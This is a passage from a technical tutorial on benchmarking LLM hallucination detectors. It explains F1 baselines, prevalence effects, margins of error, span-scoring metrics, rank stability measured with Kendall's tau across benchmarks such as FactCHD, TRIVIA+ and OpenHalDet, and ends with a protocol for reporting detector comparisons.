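where $tp$, $fp$ and $fn$ are the numbers of correct flags, false alarms and misses. With 10% of answers false, the program scores 0.18. With 50% it scores 0.667, and with 80% it scores 0.89.

On a balanced set, GPT-3.5 scored lower than this program both with no examples (52.82) and with four (61.04). All the other models that Chen and colleagues tested without tuning or search also scored lower. GPT-3.5 with search beat the program by only two points.

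A detector that guesses gets its highest expected F1 by flagging every answer. If it flags a random share $f$ of the answers, it has precision $p$ and recall $f$, so its F1 is about $2pf/(p+f)$, which rises steadily with $f$. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that this holds for any classifier with no information, however rare the positives are. On a balanced set, where $p$ is 50%, flagging one answer in ten at random gives an F1 of 16.7%, almost exactly GPT-3.5's 16.66% on comparison items.

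They also prove that if an informative classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can reach. A detector whose best F1 is 0.70 should therefore flag every answer with at least a 35% predicted probability of being false, including many that are probably true. A school that chose its threshold this way might block far more correct answers than it wanted to.

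A score below the baseline doesn't mean that a detector is useless. The most recent published scores on FactCHD appear to be from 2025, for models released in 2024, and those for GPT-4o illustrate this. Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 61.2%. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, report an F1 of 51.89. If the set is balanced, and if one set of verdicts had produced both numbers, GPT-4o's recall and false-alarm rate would follow from them:

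| | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (reconstructed) | 42% | 19% | 61.2% | 51.9 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 66.7 |

GPT-4o has the better accuracy but the worse F1. It can separate true from false answers to some extent, but it flags too few answers to get a high F1. The reconstruction is rough because the two groups used different prompts. Xu and colleagues also use "positive" for non-hallucinated answers elsewhere in their paper, and the table assumes that they kept FactCHD's definition for this test.

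They also tested DeepSeek V3, which scored 62.98, and their own detectors. The best of these, HAD-14B, scored 66.82. That is almost the same as the score for flagging everything and well below Truth-Triangulator's 78.15, although Xu and colleagues call their results on FactCHD state of the art. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since part of Truth-Triangulator had trained on FactCHD and HAD-14B had not.

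All of this assumes that half of the answers are false. Chen and colleagues describe the two classes as balanced but give no counts, either overall or by pattern. The overall conclusion about GPT-3.5 doesn't depend on exact balance. Its score without examples is below the baseline if at least 36% of the answers are false, and its score with four examples is below the baseline if at least 44% are.

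Differences in F1 between patterns are especially sensitive to the share of false answers in each pattern, because F1 varies with prevalence. If the comparison pattern had a smaller share of false answers than the others, detectors would score lower on it even if they handled it equally well. Anyone who uses FactCHD should first count the labels in each pattern and compute a separate baseline for each.

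### What the overall score hides

Because 64% of the test items are single-fact, a detector can get much worse at another pattern while its overall score goes up. The four examples raised text-davinci-003's overall score by about two points but lowered its score on comparison items from 25.50 to 8.50.

Which detector ranks first can also depend on the weighting. The detectors compared here are tuned versions of two small open models, Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna also received paragraphs from Wikipedia.

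| | Tuned Alpaca | Tuned Vicuna with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Single-fact | 73.14 | 75.14 |
| Multi-hop | 63.34 | 65.46 |
| Comparison | 69.92 | 65.10 |
| Set-operation | 68.18 | 55.42 |
| Published overall score | 70.66 | 70.86 |
| Average weighted by number of items | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 68.6 | 65.3 |

Vicuna has the higher published score, but Alpaca leads by more than three points if the four patterns count equally, and slightly if each pattern counts in proportion to its number of items. The published score is therefore neither of these averages, and is probably the F1 of all 6,960 items pooled, which weights the patterns differently.

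To see how, write $a_g$ for the number of false answers in pattern $g$ and $c_g$ for the number that the detector flags. Since $2\,tp + fp + fn = a + c$, the pooled score is

$$F_1 = \frac{\sum_g 2\,tp_g}{\sum_g (a_g + c_g)} = \sum_g w_g F_{1,g}, \qquad w_g = \frac{a_g + c_g}{\sum_h (a_h + c_h)}$$

Pooled F1 gives a pattern less weight if the detector flags few of its answers. For example, a test might have two patterns, each with 50 false answers and 50 true ones. The detector flags 50 answers in the first pattern, 40 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.80. In the second it flags only 10, six of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.20. The plain average is 0.50, but the pooled F1 is 92/160 ≈ 0.58. Pooling therefore reduces the penalty for flagging few answers in a pattern, and it weights the patterns differently for different detectors on the same test.

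The right weights for the pattern scores depend on which questions users ask. Vicuna leads by about two points on single-fact and multi-hop items but trails by about five on comparisons and 13 on set operations. If a school weights each score by that pattern's share of its pupils' questions, and comparisons and set operations are equally common, it should prefer Vicuna only if each makes up less than about 9% of the questions. In FactCHD they make up 10% and 11%.

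Some of these gaps could be chance, especially in the smaller patterns. F1 depends only on $J$, the share of correct flags among all correct flags, false alarms and misses, because $F_1 = 2J/(1+J)$. If there are $m$ such answers, the standard error of F1 is approximately

$$\text{SE}(F_1) \approx \frac{2}{(1+J)^2}\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{m}}$$

If half of the answers to the 706 comparison items are false, and precision and recall are both 0.70, the detector makes about 247 correct flags, 106 false alarms and 106 misses, so $m = 459$ and $J = 0.54$. The standard error is 0.020, so the 95% margin is about ±4 points. The same calculation gives a margin of about ±1.5 points for single-fact items and ±1.2 points for the whole test set.

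The margin on the difference between two detectors is about 1.4 times the margin on a single detector's score if their mistakes are independent, and smaller if they tend to fail on the same items. Vicuna's overall lead of 0.2 points is therefore too small to show that it is better, and its deficit of 4.8 points on comparisons could be chance. Its deficit of 12.8 points on set operations is too large to attribute to chance. These margins cover only the choice of test items. Retraining a model with a different random seed could also change its scores, and Chen and colleagues report only one result for each set-up.

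### Giving the detector the facts

A low score on a pattern could mean that the detector lacks the necessary facts or that it can't reason with them. An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They retrained Alpaca, supplying the facts used to build each item (which they call "golden evidence") in one version and the five Wikipedia paragraphs ranked highest by a word-matching search in another.

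| F1 of tuned Alpaca | No evidence | Wikipedia paragraphs | Facts behind the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact | 73.16 | 73.86 | 82.68 |
| Multi-hop | 63.34 | 67.30 | 96.10 |
| Comparison | 69.92 | 68.24 | 70.50 |
| Set-operation | 68.18 | 67.38 | 87.90 |
| Overall | 70.66 | 71.32 | 83.56 |

The right facts raised the overall score by 12.9 points, while the Wikipedia paragraphs raised it by only 0.7. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to their simple search method and to Wikipedia covering only some of FactCHD's subjects. Better retrieval should therefore help a lot, at least with multi-hop and set-operation items.

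Alpaca's 96.10 on multi-hop items could come mostly from matching words, rather than from following a chain of facts once it had them. In the item about the university that Yao Ming's wife attended, for example, a detector could reject the false founding date, March 1954, just by noticing that it doesn't appear in the evidence.

This shortcut doesn't work for comparisons. If the evidence gives only the heights of Chris Paul and Franklin Roosevelt, the detector has to compare the two numbers to tell who was taller. Alpaca's score on comparisons barely changed when it got the facts, which suggests that a small 2023 model couldn't make the comparison reliably.

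Another possible explanation is that Alpaca was doing little better than flagging every answer, with or without evidence. Both its comparison scores, 69.92 and 70.50, are within the four-point margin of 66.7, the score for flagging everything. Before tuning, with four examples in its prompt, it scored 8.86 on comparisons. Tuning raised this by 61 points, but flagging every answer would have raised it by 58. Precision and recall would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues don't report them.

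The result for comparisons may not apply to other models. Search raised GPT-3.5's score on comparisons from 32.20 to 44.08, a larger gain than on any other pattern. This isn't clear evidence that search helped it compare things, because a detector that starts so far below the baseline can also improve just by flagging more answers.

Xu and colleagues found a similar split on their own test set when they added a retrieved Wikipedia passage to HAD-14B's input. The F1 for "factual inference errors", which include confusing two events or getting cause and effect in the wrong order, rose from 26.87 to 52.17. For "factual recall errors", where a single fact is wrong, it rose only from 35.90 to 37.84. They conclude that their model especially needs outside knowledge when it has to connect several facts. However, the two groups had just 54 and 66 items. The detector also had to name the right type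 of error, so part of the gain could come from sorting errors better instead of finding more of them.

FactCHD's patterns are hard to compare, partly because the single-fact items come from texts and the rest from knowledge graphs. A claim about climate or health in a text is often harder to verify than a date in a graph. With the facts supplied, Alpaca scored 13 points lower on single-fact items than on multi-hop ones, although checking one fact should be easier than checking a chain of them.

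The tuned detectors also trained on data made in the same way as the test, so they could learn how ChatGPT tends to write false answers and that about half of the answers are false. In results from 2025, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.16 on FactCHD after Xu and colleagues trained it on about 90,000 other examples, mostly with errors that GPT-4o had inserted. The older and smaller Llama 2 7B scored 74.73 after training on FactCHD's own data. Much of that ten-point gap probably comes from the match between training and test data, though the two training sets also cover different tasks.

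A builder could remove the first problem by making single-fact items from the same graph as the others. To test whether a detector follows a chain, the builder could add facts that lead to a wrong answer of the same kind, such as the founding date of another university. A detector that only checks whether the answer's date appears in the evidence would then wrongly accept March 1954 if that was the other university's founding date.

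### Scoring marks within an answer

In FactCHD, a detector gives one verdict per answer. A detector that marks the false words needs a different score, and the choice of score matters even more for that task. In Belikova and Rykov's example, one prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, but the metric and the unit of the labels change together, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the metric.

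Keeping the label fixed isolates the effect of how much text a detector marks. For example, in the answer "Afonso II's mother was Queen Urraca of Castile", the label might cover the 23 characters of "Queen Urraca of Castile", while one detector marks only "Urraca" and another marks "was Queen Urraca of Castile".

| Metric | What it rewards | Marks "Urraca" | Marks "was Queen Urraca of Castile" |
|---|---|---|---|
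| Exact span F1 | Identical boundaries | 0 | 0 |
| Character F1 | Shared characters | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Character IoU | Shared characters as a fraction of all those marked or labelled | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Span Coverage F1 | Marks that lie entirely inside a label | 1.00 | 0 |

The second detector scores higher on Character F1 and IoU, while the first scores higher on Span Coverage F1. Both detectors found the error, but both score zero on exact matching.

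Belikova and Rykov proposed Span Coverage F1 because people often disagree about where an error begins and ends. They studied 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps every annotator's marks. When two annotators marked different stretches of the same answer, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's in 22% of cases.

To see how much this affects scores, they treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored the same marks twice, first against the characters that most of the other annotators had marked, then against every character that at least one of the others had marked. With the broader reference, exact span F1 fell from 0.29 to 0.07 and character F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.57, while Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.75.

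Span Coverage F1 has a serious weakness, which Belikova and Rykov point out. A detector that marks a single character inside each error scores a perfect 1.00, even though these marks covered only 3% of the labelled text on average in their test. They recommend also reporting character F1 or IoU if it matters how much of each error the detector finds. The school only wants to hold back false answers, so it would be simpler to treat any mark as a flag on the whole answer and score those flags.

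## Ranking detectors and testing whether the order holds

A school choosing a detector for its history chatbot cares more about how the detectors rank than about their exact scores. A score describes how a detector did on one set of answers. People usually read a ranking as a prediction that the same detector will also be ahead on other answers, which is a much stronger claim.

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of detectors and checks whether the same one is ahead in both rankings. With $n$ detectors there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and if $C$ of them agree and $D$ disagree,

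$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose one benchmark ranks an LLM judge first, followed by a claim checker, a sampling method and a probe. A second benchmark ranks the claim checker last and keeps the others in the same order. The claim checker is now below the sampling method and the probe instead of above them, so the benchmarks disagree on two of the six pairs and Kendall's $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs that agree is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is two thirds here.

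Two detectors that swap places affect tau equally whether their scores differ by 0.001 or 0.3, so tau needs to be read alongside the scores and their margins of error.

### Six detectors on three benchmarks

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the same six detectors on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, and on the question-answering parts of HaluEval and RAGTruth. HaluEval's false answers come from a model prompted to write them, while those in the other two benchmarks occurred naturally.

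TRIVIA+ takes its questions and supporting texts from five existing datasets. A large commercial model answered the questions, and TRIVIA+ kept those where the model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, which raised the share of hallucinations. Two smaller models answered the same questions. Annotators then compared each sentence of the answers with the supporting text, so the labels measure faithfulness to that text. They labeled a whole answer a hallucination if the text contradicted or did not mention even one of its claims. Of the 3,224 answers, 35% were hallucinated. The supporting texts average 9,300 characters, compared with about 340 in HaluEval. Annotation was hard, with single annotators right about 77% of the time and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46.

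Three of the six detectors use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge: one with a plain prompt, one with three solved examples added, and one with a prompt that an automatic tool had improved. Two are versions of SelfCheckGPT, which compares the answer with three newly sampled ones. The sixth is Mistral 7B, which the researchers fine-tuned separately on each benchmark's training data. The table shows F1 scores, with ranks in brackets.

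| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 (1st) | 0.671 (1st) | 0.663 (5th) |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.870 (2nd) | 0.342 (6th) | 0.614 (6th) |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 (3rd) | 0.346 (5th) | 0.675 (3rd) |
| Judge with an improved prompt | 0.843 (4th) | 0.538 (4th) | 0.670 (4th) |
| Judge with three examples | 0.828 (5th) | 0.628 (2nd) | 0.692 (2nd) |
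| Plain judge | 0.825 (6th) | 0.617 (3rd) | 0.694 (1st) |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | about 0.30 | 0.52 |

Between HaluEval and TRIVIA+, the plain judge moves from last to first and the fine-tuned detector from first to fifth. Only 2 of the 15 pairs of detectors keep the same order and 13 reverse, so $\tau = (2 - 13)/15 \approx -0.73$. The two benchmarks with natural errors agree only weakly, with $\tau = 0.20$.

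Part of the drop in scores comes from the prevalence of hallucinations, which is 50% in HaluEval, 35% in TRIVIA+ and, judging by the detectors' precision, recall and accuracy, about 18% in the RAGTruth test set. But prevalence can't explain why the judge overtook the fine-tuned detector, because a detector that catches more hallucinations and has a lower false alarm rate has the higher F1 at any prevalence. On HaluEval, the fine-tuned detector caught more hallucinations than the judge (99% against 87%) and raised far fewer false alarms. On TRIVIA+, the judge caught more (82% against 77%), with about the same rate of false alarms (29% against 30%).

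The more likely explanation is that HaluEval's prompted errors have a recognisable style, which a detector can learn from HaluEval's training data. This would fit the evidence that its false answers contain artifacts of how they were constructed. However, the benchmarks also differ in text length, the models that wrote the answers and the labelling method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

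The reversal is also less certain than a tau of −0.73 suggests. The TRIVIA+ test set has 645 answers, which gives the judge's F1 a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The top five detectors are within 3.1 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance. The six detectors belong to only three families, so the 15 pairwise comparisons are far from independent.

The reversal disappears when AUROC replaces F1. Eight pairs of detectors keep the same order on both benchmarks and seven switch, for a tau of 0.07, and SelfCheckGPT with Claude comes first on TRIVIA+. Each metric favours some detectors. AUROC favours those that give graded scores, because a judge that answers only yes or no has a single threshold. F1 favours SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector here, because the researchers chose their thresholds on the test answers. Under both metrics, the fine-tuned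 detector has a large lead on HaluEval but none on TRIVIA+. Its AUROC was 0.999 on HaluEval, where the next best detector reached 0.908, and 0.777 on TRIVIA+, where SelfCheckGPT with Claude reached 0.795.

Even within TRIVIA+, the order depends on the length of the supporting text. For texts under 1,000 characters, SelfCheckGPT with Claude led with an F1 of 0.739, followed by the fine-tuned detector at 0.725 and the plain judge at 0.712. Above 5,000 characters, the judge led with 0.621 and the fine-tuned detector was last with 0.504. The tau between these two orders is 0.07. The researchers had left the longest 16% of texts out of the fine-tuned detector's training data, which may have contributed to its poor result on long texts. The judge's overall rank is therefore little reason to prefer it for short documents.

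### Test labels written by a judge

Human labels are expensive, so Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues also measured what happens when a language model writes the test labels. They scored four of the detectors against the model's labels, the human labels, and the human labels with 15% flipped at random.

| F1 on TRIVIA+ | Human labels | Labels from a language model | 15% flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
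| Judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Judge with an improved prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

The language model's labels were right 74.9% of the time, the same accuracy as the plain judge, so they are probably that judge's own verdicts. The detectors that gained most are the same judge with a changed prompt, so their scores above 0.9 mainly measure agreement with the plain judge, including where it was wrong.

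Only one of the six pairs of detectors changes order, but the gaps between their scores change a lot. By the human labels, the judge with three examples leads SelfCheckGPT by 1.7 points, which could be chance. By the model's labels, it leads by 16.6 points, and a reader would reasonably conclude that it is much better. Random errors instead pull all four scores down to between 0.607 and 0.620, which hides differences between the detectors.

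### Comparisons across many settings

Two larger studies from 2026 show which changes disturb the order. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, ranging from token probabilities to disagreement among repeated answers. It used three small models from 2023 and four datasets: RAGTruth and three tasks from HalluLens (short answers, long answers and questions about things that don't exist).

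When they kept the model fixed and changed the dataset, the average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% of pairs stayed in the same order. A coin toss would give 50%. When they kept the dataset fixed and changed the model, the order was more stable:

| Dataset | Average tau between models | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 0.71 | 86% |
| Short answers | 0.66 | 83% |
| RAGTruth | 0.34 | 67% |
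| Nonexistent things | 0.30 | 65% |

One method measures how far repeated answers to the same question imply one another. It had the highest AUROC of all 46 methods on Mistral 7B's short answers, at 0.81, but scored 0.29 on RAGTruth, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether other words the model was likely to choose would have changed the meaning of a claim, scored 0.75 on the short answers and 0.76 on RAGTruth.

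The datasets test different kinds of failure as well as different subjects. RAGTruth measures faithfulness, the short answers measure factual correctness, and the questions about nonexistent things measure whether a model declines. The low tau is therefore good evidence that a ranking for one kind of failure doesn't carry over to another. It is weaker evidence about whether a ranking carries over between two benchmarks that test the same kind.

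Several parts of the order did hold. Methods that measure how unusual an answer's activations are did badly nearly everywhere, and two of them were among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing the LLM judge that labelled the HalluLens answers hardly affected the comparison, even for long answers, where the second judge found fewer errors. On RAGTruth, the methods also ranked similarly whether the errors were conflicts with the text or baseless additions, which suggests that an error type can be worth labelling even if it makes little difference to the ranking.

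The second study is Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, who ran 17 detector versions on 17 datasets with four newer models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. For each model and dataset, every detector received the same answers, with labels from GPT-4o mini. The published averages over all datasets give these values of tau:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
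|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | – | – | 0.85 |

The order is thus fairly stable across the four models, especially at the top, where the simple probe SAPLMA always came first or second. The results between tasks are mixed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tau is 0.68 between general question answering and RAGTruth, much higher than the first study would suggest, but only 0.16 between question answering and writing code.

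The code result is uncertain because one of the two code datasets had just 33 test items. On that dataset, one version of SelfCheckGPT has a 95% interval of 31 to 76 with Llama 3.2 3B, where guessing would score 50. A ranking based on such scores would change a lot with a new sample of test items.

Two choices in OpenHalDet probably make the order look more stable than a user would find it. First, the trained probes learn from labelled answers in the same dataset used to test them. Their consistent lead shows they do well when a user has labelled examples of the right kind, but other probes fell to about chance when Dubanowska and colleagues tested them on new data. Second, Li, Fang and colleagues decided whether a high or a low score should mean "hallucinated" after seeing the test labels. Under that rule, the AUROC of 0.29 from the first study would become 0.71, and a method whose scores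 are reversed on one dataset would look consistently good.

Detectors can rank in much the same order on deliberately written errors as on natural ones. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams tried to find hallucinations in answers about images. Part of the test set had errors that people wrote on purpose, and part had natural errors from answers that an LLM judge had preselected. The teams' rankings on these two parts were very similar, with Spearman correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 across four languages and three metrics. (Spearman's correlation, like tau, runs from −1 to 1, but it uses the differences between ranks.) Rankings on randomly chosen answers agreed less well with those on the written errors, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.91.

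The contrast with HaluEval may come from the training data. The competition's training set contained no errors written by people, so no team could train a detector on the style of such errors. The teams also ranged from very weak to strong, which makes the broad order easier to reproduce.

The teams' exact ranks were much less certain. Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test set 25,000 times and re-ranked the teams each time. The winning English team placed anywhere from 1st to 10th in the middle 95% of these rankings. A competition can therefore distinguish good detectors from poor ones, but it may not show which detector is best.

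### A reversal based on 17 correct answers

Small samples can also produce a dramatic reversal. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 200 trivia questions. These are the AUROC values, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap among repeated answers | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
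| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Semantic entropy ranks last on Llama and first on Qwen. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.80, and Kendall's tau is −0.67. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts" between models.

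Four detectors can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 8 of these have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.80, positive or negative, with any given order. Two unrelated rankings would therefore show a correlation this strong a third of the time.

The scores behind the rankings are also weak, because only 12 of Llama's answers and 5 of Qwen's counted as correct. Each of Qwen's correct answers accounts for a fifth of a detector's AUROC, so ranking one of them as the most suspicious answer instead of the least would lower the AUROC by 0.20, far more than the 0.036 gap between the first and last detectors on Qwen.

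The accuracy of 2.5% to 6% is suspiciously low for this question set. The labels came mainly from exact matching with reference answers, which may have marked correct answers wrong when they were written as full sentences. Mittal and Mittal acknowledge the small number of correct answers and describe the result only as a counterexample. Even that claim is too strong, because the intervals overlap too much to show a clear order of detectors for either model, let alone a reversal.

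### Ranking models with an imperfect detector

Researchers also use detectors to rank the models that write the answers. An imperfect detector can still rank them correctly if its error rates are the same for every model. For example, if it wrongly flags 10% of correct answers and misses 20% of false ones, it will measure true hallucination rates of 10% and 15% as 17% and 20.5%, which are too high but in the right order.

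The problem is that a detector's error rates can differ between models. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five detectors that check claims against documents, using human labels from 11 datasets. The detectors tended to flag supported claims that were heavily paraphrased, and to miss unsupported claims that shared many words with the document. An invented example shows what this can do to a ranking:

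| | Model that paraphrases | Model that copies |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 10% | 15% |
| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Hallucinations missed | 20% | 40% |
| Apparent hallucination rate | 26% | 13% |

The model that paraphrases hallucinates less but appears to hallucinate twice as much.

A detector's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it overestimates or underestimates models' error rates. On one set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a small trained detector had the same balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported claims). But GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the models' error rate by 12.3 percentage points, while the small detector overestimated it by 11.2. The size of the mistake also depended on which model wrote the text. On summaries of recent news, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged the error rates of small models by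 7.3 points and those of large models by only 0.8, so it would exaggerate the difference between them.

Godbole and Jia then compared detectors' rankings of pairs of models with human labels on eight datasets. A detector got a pair wrong if it found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that they did show. On average, GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a detector trained for this task, got 20% wrong. No detector rated a model significantly better when the human labels showed it was significantly worse.

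They recommend having people label some answers from each model under comparison, because error rates measured on one model may not apply to another. Adjusting the threshold can also help. On RAGTruth's questions, they used labelled claims from one model to choose the threshold that brought the estimated error rate closest to the true rate. This reduced the average gap between the two rates on the other models from 14.4 points to 3.4. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy instead increased the gap to 20.2 points.

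### A protocol for reporting a comparison

Suppose the school now wants to publish its comparison of the LLM judge and the claim checker, so that other schools can use it.

1. Give every detector the same answers, and score them all against the same labels. People should write or check the test labels, since wrong ones can change the order, as MiniCheck's fall after label corrections showed. If a detector can't process some answers, the report should say how many and how it scored them. ReDeEP, for example, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the answers in TRIVIA+, and Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave those a neutral score.

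2. Include simple baselines, such as flagging everything, answer length and a plain LLM judge. On Llama 2 13B's answers in RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, ahead of all 46 uncertainty methods. Among answers of similar length its average was only 0.54 to 0.57, so a detector that beats it there is finding something else. Costs belong in the same table. In OpenHalDet's measurements, one version of SelfCheckGPT took 444 seconds per 100 answers and a simple token-probability score took 4.5.

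3. Report an interval for the difference between detectors, not just one for each score. The detectors read the same answers, so the comparison should be paired. Say the two detectors get these results on 300 answers:

   | | Claim checker right | Claim checker wrong | Total |
   |---|---|---|---|
   | Judge right | 225 | 30 | 255 |
   | Judge wrong | 15 | 30 | 45 |
   | Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

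The judge's accuracy is 85% and the claim checker's is 80%. If these results came from two separate samples, the 5-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of 6.1 points, so it could be due to chance. But both detectors were tested on the same answers, and only the 45 that one got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. Accounting for this reduces the margin to 4.3 points, so the judge's lead is probably real. For F1 or AUROC, the school can draw 300 answers at random with replacement, compute the difference between the detectors on that draw, and repeat this 1,000 times. The range covering the middle 95% of those differences is the 95% confidence interval.

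4. Show the results by pattern type, with the number of true and false answers in each, and weight any overall score by how often pupils ask each kind of question.

5. Repeat the test on other benchmarks, including at least one with natural errors and one from a different source. For the school, all of them should measure factual correctness. With many detectors, tau summarises how well the orders agree, but it should appear next to the number of detectors and the scores. With two detectors it can only be 1 or −1, so the school should compare the sizes of the differences instead. If the judge leads by 5 points on one benchmark and trails by 6 on another, an average would hide the most useful result.

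6. Declare ties. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the benchmark hasn't separated the two detectors, and they should share a place. This needs extra care when there are many detectors. The 17 in OpenHalDet make 136 pairs, so even if all were equally good, about seven pairs would show a "significant" difference at the 95% level by chance. A stricter threshold reduces this risk. Among detectors that share first place, a school can simply choose the cheapest.
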